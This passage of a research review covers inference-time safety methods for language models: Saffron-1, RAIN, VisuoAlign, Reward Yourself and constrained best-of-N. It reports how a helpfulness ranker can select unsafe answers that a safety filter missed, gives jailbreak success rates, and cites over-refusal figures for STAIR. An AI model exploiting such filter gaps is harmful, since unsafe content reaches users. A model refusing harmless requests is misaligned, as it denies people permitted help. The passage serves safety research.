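Saffron-1 reduces the compute that beam search needs by changing the reward model's output. An ordinary process reward model gives one score per call, so comparing 50 possible next tokens takes 50 calls. Saffron-1's reward model scores every possible next token in one call. Qiu and colleagues trained it on four million scores from Llama Guard, so it also learned Llama Guard's mistakes.

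The finding doesn't apply directly to STAIR. The answers in this test had at most 32 tokens, while a STAIR step is a whole block of reasoning, so STAIR calls its judge far less often for the same amount of text. Still, neither STAIR nor ARMOR shows a clear safety advantage for beam search over best-of-N. Step scores may be useful for safety even without a step-by-step search.

### Can the model supply the reward itself?

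A search can also use the policy's own judgments. In *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the policy wrote a few tokens at a time and judged whether the text so far was harmful. The search scored each piece of text by averaging the judgments of the continuations it had tried, and backtracked when the score was low. To cancel any preference for answer label A or B, the policy judged each text twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

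RAIN has a language model score its own partial answers and rewind when they score badly. This raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97%, without further training or any loss of helpfulness. LLaMA 30B had no safety training, so the result may not carry over to a policy like STAIR's, which had already learned to avoid obviously harmful answers.

Li, Zhao and Liu (2025), in *VisuoAlign*, prompt a vision-language model to score the risk of each reasoning step, and drop any step that scores above 0.5. Without this stage, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 33% to 41% on one benchmark. Voting seems to help less. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that majority voting changed each safety measure by less than half a percentage point on average.

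*Reward Yourself* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to trained reward models. It argues that ordinary reward models overlook privacy leaks and stereotypes because their training rewards helpfulness. In one example, a caller who claims to be from a pet store asks for a customer's phone number, and two leading reward models score the answers that give it out higher than those that don't.

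Their alternative makes two copies of the policy and removes different weights from each. The first copy loses weights that matter for following instructions in general but not for about 100 examples of good answers to privacy requests. It becomes more careful. The second loses weights that matter for the privacy examples but not for general instructions, and becomes less careful. Each token in an answer then gets the score

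log [p(token in careful copy) / p(token in careless copy)]

A token with a probability of 60% in the careful copy and 2% in the careless one scores log 30, or about 3.4. The reward averages only the highest and lowest token scores, because common words would otherwise outweigh the few that matter. The system discards answers with low rewards and uses an ordinary reward model to choose from the rest.

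The table shows how often the chosen answer refused to reveal private information, endorse a stereotype or take sides on a matter of taste or opinion. Each figure is an average over four policies. In every row except the first, the system used SkyWork, an ordinary reward model, to choose from 50 answers.

| Selection | Privacy in everyday scenarios | Email addresses | Stereotypes | Personal preferences |
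|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 48.3% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| SkyWork | 80.3% | 61.8% | 79.3% | 32.0% |
| SkyWork and Llama Guard | 82.5% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 36.0% |
| SkyWork and a trained classifier | 81.0% | 64.3% | 81.3% | 36.0% |
| SkyWork and the pruned copies | 87.0% | 80.0% | 94.5% | 65.5% |

The comparison with the trained classifier is the most informative because the classifier learned from the same examples as the pruned copies. With so few labels, a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities did better than the classifier. But the classifier scored whole answers, so this result doesn't show how well a process reward model trained on many thousands of steps would do.

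The pruned copies are also not strictly a self-reward, because they depend on outside examples of good answers. The paper tested a purer version on one policy by filtering answers with the model's own uncertainty about their safety. The refusal rate on privacy scenarios stayed at 67%, the same as with SkyWork alone, while the pruned copies raised it to 75%. On a set of plainly harmful requests, SkyWork already chose a safe answer every time, so there was no room for improvement. The case against trained reward models therefore applies mainly to harms that their training data covered poorly.

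### When ranking undoes a safety filter

Many systems first remove answers that a safety judge rejects, then return the remaining answer that a helpfulness judge scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the second stage can select unsafe answers that the first stage missed. The risk grows with the number of samples, as it does with any judge that gives its top scores to a few bad answers. If 1% of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and the helpfulness judge scores them above every safe answer, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is about 8% with eight samples and 63% with 100.

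Wachi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by sampling 256 answers to each of several hundred harmful prompts and filtering them with Llama Guard. They then ranked the answers with one of two reward models and used the HarmBench classifier to decide which were unsafe. With a single sample, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With all 256, the figure rose to 13.4% when Beaver, an older reward model, ranked the answers, but fell to 6.8% with a newer SkyWork model. Both models ranked the same filtered answers, so the difference came entirely from the ranking.

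STAIR is less exposed to this failure because its reward ranks every answer judged safe above every answer judged unsafe, and a single process reward model is trained on that combined ranking. But a detailed harmful answer that the policy misjudged as safe still gets a top reward. Wachi and colleagues studied only independent samples, but suggest that a tree search could worsen the failure by repeatedly steering towards high scores.

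### Needless refusals and human labels

AURA, Saffron-1 and VisuoAlign don't report how selection affects harmless requests. *Reward Yourself* found no refusals among 500 ordinary chat prompts, but none of the prompts involved privacy or bias. A better test would include requests such as one for a shop's public phone number, because a judge trained to protect phone numbers might wrongly give the answer a low score.

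*ARMOR* tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, but only without selection. Its model accepted 86.0% of those in XSTest. On the same test, STAIR's Qwen model accepted 86.0% after learning from GPT-4o's examples and 71.6% after the three self-rewarded rounds, so much of this model's over-refusal appeared during those rounds. The cause could be the self-judgements or the jailbreak prompts that the later rounds added. ARMOR avoids one possible cause by counting every answer to a harmless training prompt as safe, so its judge can't wrongly mark those answers as unsafe.

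No published study seems to have used both a self-reward and a trained process reward model to choose among the same answers on a safety task, and then had people label the results. *STAIR* compares the two scoring methods, but GPT-4o graded the safety of the answers. *AURA* has human comparisons, but only between its full system and answers produced without selection. *RAIN* also used human judges, but did not include a trained reward model in the comparison. A fair study would need harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
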